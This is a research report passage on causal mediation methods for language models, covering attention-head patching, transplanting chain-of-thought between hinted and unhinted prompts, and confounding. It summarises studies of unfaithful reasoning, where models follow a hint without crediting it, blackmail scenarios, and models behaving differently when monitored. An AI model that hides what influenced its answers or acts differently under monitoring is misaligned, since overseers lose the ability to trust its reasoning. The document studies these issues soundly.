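The figure for gender bias and Vig and colleagues' finding that the two indirect effects were about equal can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A rank correlation counts a head with almost no effect as much as an important one, so tiny interactions can reorder the heads with the smallest effects. The methods also differed, since Vig and colleagues patched attention weights and the later study patched the heads' outputs. Still, the earlier result no longer supports a general assumption that direct and indirect effects add up. Vig and colleagues had noted that this additivity depends on there being no interaction.

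The heads for indirect object identification show what goes wrong. Wang and colleagues had worked out their roles by 2023, partly by disabling whole groups of heads. Some heads in the early layers detect that a name has occurred before. *S-inhibition* heads pass this on to the end of the sentence, which keeps the model from choosing the repeated name. *Name movers* then copy the other name to the output, and *negative name movers* push against the right answer. These are the average effects of five of them in GPT-2 small, in units of logit difference, with ranks among the 144 heads in brackets:

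| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1st) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12th) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142nd) |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | 0.020 (19th) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2nd) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1st) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144th) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144th) |

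L9H9 has by far the largest pure indirect effect. Patching only its output into the run with three unrelated names raises the score of "Mary" over "John" by 2.575. But removing its contribution from the treated run lowers the score by only 0.294, because the rest of the network compensates for most of the loss. An analyst who ranked heads by total indirect effect would consider L9H9 minor and would mistake L9H6 for a head that harms performance on the task.

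The pure effect misses most of the heads that detect repetition. Their output is useful only if later heads are also processing the sentence about Mary and John, and in the untreated run the later heads are processing something else. The nine heads that detect the repeated name or supply information for detecting it are all among the top 26 by total indirect effect, but only L5H5 is among the top 26 by pure effect. Most researchers patch in the direction that gives the total effect here, so they are more likely to miss name movers and their backups than the detectors.

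Which indirect effect is called pure depends on which prompt the analyst calls the treatment, so the pure effect is not the head's real contribution, nor is the interaction a contamination of it. If the prompt with three unrelated names were the treatment, the same four runs would give L9H9 a pure indirect effect of −0.294 and a total indirect effect of −2.575. Only the interaction, −2.281, would stay the same. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction as a finding. A large negative value suggests that other parts of the network can perform the head's function, and a large positive value suggests that the head depends on them.

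Researchers often check patching methods on small transformers that a compiler builds from a program, because the right answer is then known. A method that performs well on these networks may still fail on a trained model. In 99 of 129 compiled networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so later computation mostly adds the contributions.

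### Heads in groups

Reporting both effects for every head doubles the work and still leaves out how heads affect each other. If an analyst patches heads A and B together in the treated run, the joint effect is

total indirect effect of A + total indirect effect of B + cross-interaction

and single patches give no information about the last term. A group of three heads has three pairs and one triple to account for, and the number of terms roughly doubles with each further head.

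The cross-interaction can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the 26 known heads together, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they patched all 144 heads. The other 118 heads support the right answer while the 26 are working normally, and patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the 26 are disabled, the same 118 heads favour the wrong name, and patching them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

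Even the sign of a head's own interaction does not reliably indicate how that head relates to particular other heads. Four of the heads labelled as backups for the name movers behave much like name movers and have negative interactions, as expected if other heads duplicate their work. But disabling the name movers barely changed the effects of three of these four. A different backup head, L10H2, has an interaction of only −0.07, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were disabled.

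A large model has too many groups of heads to test them all. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to search for the important ones. It is a follow-up to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* and has the same first author, so it is not an independent check. The title refers to the tendency of networks to compensate for disabled components.

The proposal borrows an idea from philosophical work on causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw suggests that it made no difference. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. The fact held fixed is called a *witness*, which is unrelated to a "recanting witness".

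In a network, the witnesses are later heads that the analyst holds at their pre-patch values so that they cannot compensate for the patch. On indirect object identification, the total indirect effect was 0.14 for the name movers as a group and 0.74 for their backups. With later heads held fixed, and averaged over different choices of which to hold, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60, so the name movers ranked first. But 1.16 is the name movers' effect in a network that is prevented from adapting, while 0.14 is closer to what would happen if someone actually disabled them.

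The search method, JuntaLearner, scores each head by how likely it is to belong to the group. It repeatedly samples groups according to these scores, patches each group, measures the effect, and raises the scores of heads whose inclusion makes the effect larger. The groups start large so that the search can find heads that matter only in combination, then shrink so that it can separate those heads from others that were merely in the same group.

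*Slaying the Hydra* compares the resulting rankings with others on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It uses three measures, all giving extra weight to small groups of heads. The first is how much performance the model loses when the analyst patches the chosen heads, and the second is how much it keeps when the analyst patches all the others. The third is the performance lost on the intended task minus the average damage to other tasks.

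| Ranking method | Performance lost | Performance kept | Loss minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Total indirect effect, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, the new method is barely better than patching heads one at a time. The tuned version does better, but its settings were chosen for scoring highest on each task and measure, so some of its lead may be luck. Training the method on large groups first gave better predicted results on all three models than training it on single heads throughout, which is clearer evidence that groups matter.

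Pinning every available later head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved the score that subtracts damage to other tasks and lowered the other two. The scores probably fell because some heads affect the answer through later heads. For example, L5H5 acts largely through the S-inhibition heads, so pinning those heads removes this effect along with the unwanted compensation.

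Speed is a more definite advantage of the search, at least for large models. Patching one head at a time takes a run for every head on every prompt, while the compute needed for the search does not depend on the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, and single-head patching took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, the search was two to eight times slower than single-head patching, so an analyst working with GPT-2 can measure both effects for every head and then patch the suspicious ones in groups.

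## Written reasoning as the mediator

Patching an activation requires access to a model's internals, but changing a model's written reasoning only requires control over the text that the model continues from. An analyst with that control can take reasoning written for one prompt and place it after another prompt, which researchers call *transplanting*. As in the example of the professor's hint, the hint is the treatment, the reasoning is the mediator and the answer is the outcome.

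### Four combinations of prompt and reasoning

With greedy decoding, the model writes one text per prompt, and the four combinations take four runs per question. With sampled decoding, each combination is an average over many texts:

1. Run the question many times without the hint and many times with it. Save the texts as draws of M(0) and M(1).
2. Cut each text just before it states the answer.
3. Place every text after the unhinted prompt and after the hinted one, and record the probability of B each time.

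Averaging over the M(0) texts gives Y(0, M(0)) and Y(1, M(0)), and averaging over the M(1) texts gives the other two. The direct and indirect effects are then the same subtractions as before. Written out, the crossed average is

average of Y(1, M(0)) = Σₘ P(B | hint, m) × P(m | no hint)

This formula has the same form as the one for ordinary data under sequential ignorability. With ordinary data, the analyst has to find runs in which the text m appeared with the hint. Here the analyst can get P(B | hint, m) from the model for any text m, even one the model would almost never write when given the hint.

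The cut in step 2 matters because a text that ends "so the answer is B" contains the answer as well as the argument for it. The model can then copy the letter, and the indirect effect will be large even if the argument had no influence.

Some services don't report probabilities, so the analyst has to sample answers and count them. Sampling more texts is usually better than sampling more answers per text. Suppose half the texts always lead to B and half never do. A hundred answers from one text then give an estimate of 0 or 1, while one answer from each of a hundred texts gives an estimate near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05.

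The averages are the same however the analyst pairs hinted texts with unhinted ones, but a claim such as "the altered reasoning changed the answer in 30 per cent of runs" depends on the pairing. Under sampled decoding, there is no natural way to choose which unhinted text to pair with a given hinted one.

### Why the full text has no hidden common cause with the answer

A model's reasoning and answer come from two steps:

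M = f(prompt, U₁)

Y = g(prompt, M, U₂)

U₁ stands for the random draws the software makes while the model writes its reasoning, and U₂ for the draws it makes when choosing the answer. The model's weights are part of f and g and do not change between runs. If we fix the exact prompt, only U₁ can make the text vary, and U₁ can affect the answer only through the text. The software draws U₂ separately, so nothing confounds the text and the answer, and the second half of sequential ignorability holds.

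The question's difficulty, which could confound reasoning and answer in the earlier example, is a property of the prompt, so it is fixed too. The model's activations don't introduce confounding either, because the model computes them from the prompt and the text so far.

An analyst could in principle learn the effect of the full text from ordinary runs on one exact prompt, but long texts hardly ever repeat, so there are no groups of runs with the same text to compare. Pooling runs from different questions would make question difficulty a confounder again. Analysts therefore tend to reduce each text to a label, such as "mentions the hint", to which the derivation no longer applies.

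Suppose a model answers one hinted question 1,000 times. It reasons carefully in half of the runs and carelessly in the other half, and it answers B in 10 per cent of the careful runs and 90 per cent of the careless ones. Its reasoning mentions the professor in 80 per cent of the careful runs and 20 per cent of the careless ones, but the mention has no effect on the answer.

| | Careful texts | Careless texts | Answers of B | Rate |
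|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the professor | 400 | 100 | 130 | 26% |
| Does not mention the professor | 100 | 400 | 370 | 74% |

Mentioning the professor seems to lower the rate of B by 48 percentage points. The prompt was identical in every run, so the confounder is the rest of the text.

One remedy is to compare runs that share the same beginning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) keeps the first sentences of a text, lets the model write the next sentence and everything after it many times, and compares the answers that follow different next sentences. Earlier sentences can't confound this comparison because they are the same in every run. The rest of the new sentence can still confound it, since a sentence that mentions the professor usually differs from the alternatives in other ways.

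The derivation depends on three conditions, the first of which is that the analyst has the full reasoning text. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, note that the companies behind the most capable models withhold it. If the analyst transplants only a summary, any influence through the missing parts counts as direct. The visible reply is not an adequate substitute, because it can omit a cue that the reasoning mentions. In their tests of three models, a misleading cue went unmentioned in 2 to 19 per cent of the reasoning texts but in 10 to 93 per cent of the replies. For one model, the reasoning text included only the part its provider exposes.

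The same model version must also write the reasoning and the answer. If a service switches between versions without notice, the version is a common cause of both.

Only the reasoning text may carry over from the hinted prompt. Reusing the key-value cache from the hinted run can save time compared with having the model process the transplanted text again, but the cached entries at the reasoning tokens can hold information about the hint that the words lack. The mediator is then the text plus those activations, and the indirect effect may be larger than the text alone can explain.

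### Hints that never appear in the reasoning

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava used transplants to test the common claim that reasoning is unfaithful if a hint changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it. Anthropic compares such reasoning to a student who is slipped a note with the answer before an exam and dishonestly writes out some other derivation instead of crediting the note.

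Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on 2,376 questions from ARC-Easy, 500 from OpenbookQA and 229 from StrategyQA. They repeated the work on the last two sets with two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B. The hint was a professor's opinion, a metadata tag containing the answer, or black squares marking the answer. It always pointed to a randomly chosen option other than the model's original answer. These are the numbers of OpenbookQA questions on which the model switched to the hinted option, with the number whose reasoning did not credit the hint in brackets:

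| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54 (54) | 36 (36) | 39 (39) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 292 (233) | 488 (484) | 27 (27) |
| Llama-3-8B | 179 (175) | 368 (368) | 45 (45) |
| Qwen-3-32B | 84 (55) | 156 (147) | 65 (65) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 174 (120) | 488 (471) | 6 (6) |

Nearly all of this reasoning is unfaithful by the usual test. The mediation analysis tested whether the hint still influences the answer through reasoning that doesn't mention it. The outcome was the probability of the hinted option, and the analysis estimated the pure direct and pure indirect effects.

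With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. For Llama-3-8B it exceeded the direct effect on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA, while for Gemma the direct effect was clearly larger on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata hints, and the indirect effect with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the reasoning contributes little when a tag contains the answer, whereas a subtler mark influences the answer through the reasoning.

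One of their examples shows how reasoning can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Asked whether a coin can be transported along a sea of mercury, a model first wrote that mercury's high viscosity would hold the coin back, and answered no. When told that a professor favoured yes, it wrote that mercury has very low viscosity and would carry the coin along, and answered yes. The second text makes a different argument but never mentions the professor. Like several other published examples, it also ends by stating its answer. If such endings stayed in the transplanted texts, part of the indirect effect comes from the model copying the stated answer.

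For Qwen-3-32B with metadata hints, the indirect effect was negative on both sets of questions. When the hint was removed from the prompt, reasoning written with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely than reasoning written without it. On questions where the hint still changed the answer, it must have acted directly or through an interaction.

Two exclusions affect how widely these results apply. Zaman and Srivastava left out Qwen-3-32B on OpenbookQA with the professor's hint because all of its texts contained words related to the hint. A second language model, acting as judge, had classed 55 of those texts as not crediting the hint. On 100 cases that the researchers labelled by hand, this judge found only 31 per cent of the texts that credited the hint. The researchers also left out Llama-3-8B on two sets with black squares, because most of its reasoning was empty or consisted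 of a repeated end marker. The analysis therefore covers only readable reasoning that contains no words related to the hint, and the hint itself can affect which texts meet those conditions.

The two published effects are not enough to calculate what share of a hint's influence passed through the reasoning. With the invented numbers from the start of the report, the effects would be 0.15 and 0.20. Dividing the second by their sum gives 57 per cent, which matches neither correct share (40 and 70 per cent). The calculation also needs the outcome with both the hint and the hinted reasoning. An ordinary hinted run provides this, so adding it takes almost no extra work.

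The results undermine the inference that reasoning played no part in the answer if it omits the hint, but they don't show that the reasoning explains the answer well. Someone reading the second argument about mercury can check its claims about viscosity and flow, but can't learn from it that a professor's opinion prompted the argument. Whether that text is faithful depends on whether "faithful" means reporting an influence or transmitting it.

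Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions reflect incomplete reporting, because a model that writes its reasoning repeatedly will often mention the hint at least once. With the professor's hint, Gemma did so within 16 attempts in close to 90 per cent of cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person monitoring the model usually reads one text, and even if each text had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent attempts would produce at least one mention 89 per cent of the time.

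### Faithfulness as the absence of a direct effect

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, define faithfulness purely in terms of transmission. With Z for the prompt, X for the reasoning and Y for the answer, reasoning is faithful if

P(Y | Z, X) = P(Y | X)

Once we know the reasoning, knowing the prompt doesn't help us predict the answer. In the notation used here, Y(1, m) = Y(0, m) for every text m, so every controlled direct effect is zero and so is the interaction. The argument about mercury could meet this definition without mentioning the professor, and so could reasoning that consisted only of "the answer is B". Wang and colleagues note that forcing the text alone to determine the answer may lead a model to write only the answer.

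The definition also counts harmless uses of the prompt as direct effects. For example, a model may need to look back at the question to see which letter goes with "closed circuit".

*CASE* trains models towards this standard. The training data include reasoning altered to support a different answer, prompts with misleading cues added, and prompts with the question removed. In each case the model learns to give the answer the reasoning supports. When the trained model answers, *CASE* also blocks the answer tokens from attending to the prompt. On three models and four benchmarks, Wang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 37 per cent in faithfulness scores over the strongest alternatives.

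The block prevents the answer from attending directly to the prompt, but the model still computes the activations at the reasoning tokens with access to the prompt. Wang and colleagues count information in those activations as part of the reasoning, and use separate tests to check whether the visible words support the answer. A model could therefore pass a hint from the prompt to its answer through these activations, even with the block in place and no trace of the hint in the words. An analyst can test for this by keeping the words fixed, changing the prompt, and having the model process both again.

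### Following the hint through the text

A transplant can also show where in the reasoning a hint takes effect. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice problems on which a professor's hint raised the rate of the hinted wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points in DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B. For each problem they picked one text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They added its first sentence to the unhinted prompt, then its first two sentences, and so on. From each point, they let the model finish 100 times.

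The rate at which the model gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across their texts, the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had a hint.

Let pᵢ be the probability of the hinted answer after the first i sentences. Before the first sentence, it is the unhinted rate, Y(0, M(0)), and after the last it is Y(0, M(1)). The total rise in pᵢ, averaged over *all* the texts the model writes with the hint, is therefore the pure indirect effect, and the changes at each sentence add up to it.

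But Macar and colleagues chose texts that had ended in the hinted answer, and pᵢ would rise in such texts even without a hint. Suppose an unhinted model answers B 20 per cent of the time. The average of pᵢ stays at 0.20 over all its texts, but must climb from 0.20 to nearly 1 over those that end in B. To separate the hint's contribution, an analyst would also have to transplant unhinted texts that ended in B.

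Linzmayer and Elhadad used the same method on medical questions but acknowledge that they lacked this control. They compared 20 silent texts written after fabricated evidence with 20 written after a bare assertion of the wrong answer. The probability of the wrong answer typically reached one half about 35 per cent of the way through a text in the first group and 72 per cent of the way through one in the second. The difference in timing is clear, but they leave open how much of the late rise just reflects when the model would commit to any answer.

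### Editing and deleting instead of transplanting

Many studies change the reasoning by hand. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues added mistakes to the reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. With free text, it is often unclear what the new answer should be. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer. In a chemistry-marking task, for example, the model fills in a checklist of weighted items, and the ticked items determine the score. They changed the checklist, left the student's answer in the prompt, and asked the model for the score again.

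They tested 12 models on four such tasks. For Qwen-3-32B, the shares of cases in which the answer matched the intermediate text were:

| Task | Model's own text | Edited text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Checking claims | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Checking statements against tables | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

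The main measure in *Breaking the Chain* is the first column minus the last. It averaged around 20 percentage points on three of the tasks and less on the tables. This difference includes both ignored edits and plain errors. A model that adds up any checklist correctly 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will be right both times in only 72 per cent of cases. That gives a gap of 13 points even though the model never ignores an edit. Qwen's gap of 10 points in chemistry could be due to such errors.

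The fall from 0.66 to 0.27 on programs could not, because the program is still in the prompt and the model can work out the output from it. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 0.74 to 0.17 on programs.

When Somov and colleagues had models pass the intermediate text to a tool that applied the rule, the gap dropped below 3 points in most cases. They take this as evidence that much of the problem lay in applying the rule. But the tool's output depends only on the text it receives, so this test mainly measures whether the model copies the edited text. It can't show how much the model relied on that text when answering by itself.

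Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. However, the two kinds of edit involved different cases. Only texts the model had got wrong could be corrected, and those cases were probably harder.

Stronger instructions to trust the edited text had small and inconsistent effects. Training on pairs of replies, one that followed the edit and one that ignored it, worked better on some tasks. For Qwen-3-8B, the share matching both times rose from 0.52 to 0.73 in chemistry but fell from 0.31 to 0.29 on claims.

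Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that the effect of an edit depends on how hard the task is for the model. They inserted an error into one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer:

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Subject knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
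|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy without edits was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent on the three sets. Within MMLU, where the format and the types of edit were the same throughout, its rate ranged from 7.5 per cent in high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent in global facts. DeepSeek's model, which had special training in reasoning, was much less affected by the errors, and its results did not follow the same order.

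Jia and Mu attribute 98.8 per cent of the variation explained by their statistical model to difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the type of edit. The type of edit still made a large difference on the hardest arithmetic, where changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5 per cent of cases and inserting a misleading sentence did so in 18.6 per cent.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model followed the inserted error, since any disturbance can make it fail a hard problem. However, wrong continuations reused more of the inserted wording than continuations that ignored the error. On a random sample, human annotators put the rates at 0, 15 and 24 per cent, which also rise, but less steeply.

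The study kept only the 7,691 of 11,390 problems that the model had first solved, so it measures how easily an error turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Recovery from the error shows that the model had another way to reach the answer. The original step may still have contributed, just as an attention head can matter even if another head would replace it.

None of these edits measures an indirect effect, because there is no hint whose influence the reasoning could carry. With the hint present throughout and m* for an edited text, the operations compare:

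| Operation | Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Move hinted reasoning to the unhinted prompt | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | Pure indirect effect of the hint |
| Move unhinted reasoning to the hinted prompt | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | Total indirect effect of the hint |
| Edit the text and ask for the answer | Y(1, m*) − Y(1, M(1)) | Effect of that particular edit |
| Edit one step and let the model continue | As above, but the model rewrites the later steps | Effect of the step, including any recovery |
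| Replace the text with dots | Y(1, dots) − Y(1, M(1)) | Effect of having no reasoning |

Deleting the reasoning can give a very different result from transplanting it. In the invented example, the probability of B is 0.70 with the hint and its own reasoning, and 0.35 with the hint and the original reasoning. Suppose that without any reasoning the model follows the professor's hint, and the probability is 0.65. Deletion then lowers the probability by only 0.05, which makes the reasoning look irrelevant, even though transplanting the original reasoning lowers it by 0.35.

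*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) instead leaves the prompt unchanged and inserts the hint into the reasoning. Any change in the answer is then an effect of the inserted text. Such a change doesn't show whether a hint in the prompt would have led the model to write something similar.

### Reasoning that does not fit its new prompt

The main objection to all these methods is that they pair a prompt with reasoning the model might never have written for it, so the model's response may be a reaction to the mismatch. Sometimes the mismatch is obvious, as when the reasoning mentions "the professor's suggestion" but the prompt has no professor. The problem can also arise when nothing in the reasoning contradicts the prompt.

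Macar and colleagues studied scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail, and inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and the like into its reasoning. The sentences were written by hand or taken from other models or from the same model in other contexts. Between 24 and 28 per cent of them had no effect on the text around them, compared with 11 per cent of sentences that the model had produced at that point. The inserted sentences also changed the final decision much less. Edits of this kind may therefore lead researchers to underestimate how much reasoning matters.

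This evidence applies less directly to transplants of whole texts, which are at least internally coherent. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that the model had produced with a hint in the prompt, but that didn't mention the hint, and moved it to the prompt without the hint. The model generally continued from it without immediately backtracking.

Newer models may be better at detecting and resisting altered reasoning. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies prefill, which is text that someone else has placed at the start of a model's output. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 detected altered reasoning with 67.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, and resisted it in 48.6 per cent of cases. With stronger prompting, the model detected 95 per cent of the alterations. These alterations pushed the model towards the opposite of a stable preference, so they were probably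 easier to notice than the slight bias in reasoning that was written with a hint but does not mention it.

The simplest check for this problem is to put a text back after its own prompt, which should reproduce the ordinary result. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the formatting or the cut. An analyst can also compute how probable each sentence of a transplanted text is under its old and new prompts. A sharp drop from old to new at one sentence marks where the text no longer fits, and the analyst can report results with and without such texts.

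Another check is to ask the model whether anyone modified its reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) has models give this verdict at the end of their output. The request changes the prompt, so it belongs in separate runs, which should include some unmodified reasoning to measure how often the model wrongly reports a change.

Transplanting reasoning in both directions also helps. Hinted reasoning may refer to a hint that the unhinted prompt lacks, while unhinted reasoning merely ignores the hint in the hinted prompt, so the two mismatches usually differ in severity. If the pure and total indirect effects agree, a mismatch is less likely to explain either. If they differ, the hint and the reasoning may really interact, or the model may be reacting to the poor fit. The analyst can then recompute both effects using only the texts that are plausible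 under both prompts.

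## Mediators that are measured but not set, and hidden common causes

Patching and transplanting let the analyst set the mediator's value, but this isn't always possible. The model's provider may withhold its activations and reasoning, or the mediator may be a property such as text length, which can't be changed without also changing the words. The analyst then records the mediator over many ordinary runs and estimates its effect from how it varies with the outcome. Randomly assigning the treatment prevents confounding in the estimates of its effect on the mediator and its total effect on the outcome, but the mediator's estimated effect on the outcome can still be confounded because the analyst did not assign the mediator.

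### A regression that finds mediation where there is none

Suppose an analyst adds a hint to a random half of a large set of questions, scores how hesitant the model's reasoning is (M), and scores how far the answer is from the correct one (Y). With U for the difficulty of the question, the scores arise like this:

M = 0.5A + U + e

Y = U + noise

The hint makes the reasoning slightly more hesitant, and difficulty increases both hesitation and error. Neither the hint nor the hesitation affects the error. U and e are independent, each with variance 1, and the analyst does not record U.

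A regression of M on A correctly gives 0.5, and a regression of Y on A correctly gives 0. But a regression of Y on both A and M gives

Y = 0.5M − 0.25A

The product of slopes then gives an estimated indirect effect of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and an estimated direct effect of −0.25. These estimates and the slope of M are all wrong, because the true value of each is zero.

The false slope arises because half of the variation in M within each arm comes from U. If a run's hesitation is one unit above the average for its arm, the question is on average half a unit harder. The best linear guess at U is therefore 0.5(M − 0.5A) = 0.5M − 0.25A. Y is U plus noise, so regressing Y on M and A gives the same expression. The false direct effect comes from the collider described earlier. When a hinted run and an unhinted run are equally hesitant, the hint accounts for some of the hesitation in the hinted run,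 so its question was probably easier.

An analyst could easily misread this result as showing that the hint causes errors by making the model hesitate and prevents equally many by some other route. The total effect of zero would not reveal the mistake, since real direct and indirect effects can also cancel out. More data would make the estimates more precise but would not correct them.

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, showed that when the mediator and outcome are both binary, an experiment that randomises only the treatment cannot establish whether the indirect effect is positive or negative without further assumptions. The range of indirect effects that fit the data always includes zero.

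### Sources of confounding in language-model data

Some common causes are properties of the prompt, and the analyst can remove them by running the same prompt many times with sampled decoding and comparing the runs. This does not remove common causes that vary from run to run.

| Possible common cause of mediator and outcome | Does it vary between runs of one exact prompt? |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question | No |
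| Topic | No |
| Length of the response | Yes |
| Other activations that vary with the mediator | Yes, at generated tokens |
| Something else that a probe or grader reads | Yes, unless it depends only on the prompt |

When the data come from many prompts, the analyst has to measure difficulty and adjust for it, as Kumaran and colleagues did, or accept that it may bias the result.

Response length is harder to deal with. A longer response has more room both to express doubt and to correct a mistake. The number of expressions of doubt may therefore vary with accuracy even if expressing doubt has no effect on accuracy, both among responses to the same prompt and across prompts.

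Length can also be a mediator with hidden causes. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, estimated how much of the treatment's effect on document quality passed through word count. On one task the treatment lowered quality scores by 4.96, and an estimated 32.6 per cent of that effect passed through word count (95 per cent interval 17.7 to 52.8). The researchers warn that an unmeasured variable may affect both length and quality. Effort is an obvious candidate, since people who try harder may write longer and better documents. The interval doesn't account for such confounding because it covers only sampling error.

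Activations tend to vary together, so an activation that has no effect on the outcome can still predict it by varying with one that does. Baek and colleagues encountered this problem when they studied how a model's responses change if it believes its conversation is monitored. They compared 200 monitored and 200 unmonitored responses from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Under monitoring, features related to being rated were 75 per cent more active, and features related to being caught were 7 per cent more active. The larger rise is consistent with behaviour aimed at pleasing evaluators, but it does not show which features influenced the responses. The researchers conclude that neither their probing nor their steering could distinguish this explanation from deliberate scheming.

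Fixing the prompt does not help when the mediator is an activation at one of the prompt's own tokens, because that activation is the same in every run of the prompt and there are no different values to compare.

A probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) or a grader can introduce confounding. If a grader sees the final answer while scoring how confident the reasoning is, the score may partly reflect the answer. The analyst can prevent this by hiding the answer from the grader. For a probe, the analyst can check where it responds. Baek and colleagues suspected that their rating features might only detect words such as "score". They found that 76 per cent of the activations occurred in the model's private reasoning rather than its final output. After they excluded all rating-related words, the features still responded to 1.64 times as many reasoning tokens with monitoring as without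 it. The evidence for that difference is modest (p = 0.043), but it makes it less likely that the features only detect rating words.

### Adjusting for the topic of the conversation

Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, made an early attempt to adjust for a confounder when locating behaviour inside a language model. They wanted to find the parts responsible for toxic output, and worried that the usual methods would instead find parts that respond to subjects such as politics, where toxic language is more common.

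The researchers had Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, two small models, complete prompts from a public collection. GPT-4 labelled 7.5 per cent of Bloomz's responses and 5.2 per cent of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The mediators were the models' MLPs, the blocks of neurons that follow the attention heads in each layer. The researchers recorded the MLPs' activations during ordinary runs without changing them.

To adjust for topic, they gave each response a weight,

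frequency of such a prompt overall / frequency of such a prompt within its topic

so that, in the weighted data, a prompt's features are unrelated to its topic. They estimated the indirect effect with a further ratio of weights, which is large when the activations recorded for one prompt would also be typical of another. Without the adjustment, a few MLPs seemed to account for much of the toxicity. With it, the contributions were more even, especially in Bloomz, and Fotouhi and colleagues conclude that toxicity is less localised than it had seemed.

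Whether this removed a spurious correlation depends on their causal graph:

topic → prompt → activation → toxicity

topic → toxicity

The second line requires topic to affect toxicity other than through the prompt, but the model has access to the topic only through the prompt. Fotouhi and colleagues also acknowledge that the prompt determines the activations. So once the prompt is fixed, topic cannot affect either the mediator or the output, and it is not a mediator-outcome confounder. Topic is one of the ways in which prompts differ, and the researchers computed it from a numerical summary of each prompt's text.

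The adjustment therefore changes the treatment. If the treatment replaces a prompt about gardening with one about politics, the MLPs that carry the topic transmit part of the effect on toxicity. An analyst may reasonably prefer to know which MLPs matter when the topic stays the same, but a different answer to that question does not make the original answer spurious. Patching can answer this second question without weighting, by using pairs of prompts on the same topic.

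Topic can become a confounder if the analyst replaces the prompt with a summary of it. Fotouhi and colleagues reduced the prompts and the activations to 25 dimensions, so prompts with similar summaries could still differ in topic and in the activations they produce. Adjusting for topic could correct some of this, but they sorted all the prompts into only three topics, each of which must contain many subjects. The toxicity rates in the three groups were 8.7, 6.6 and 7.5 per cent for Bloomz, and 5.9, 4.8 and 5.0 per cent for Phi-3-mini. With differences this small, some of the change in the results may come from the weighting procedure.

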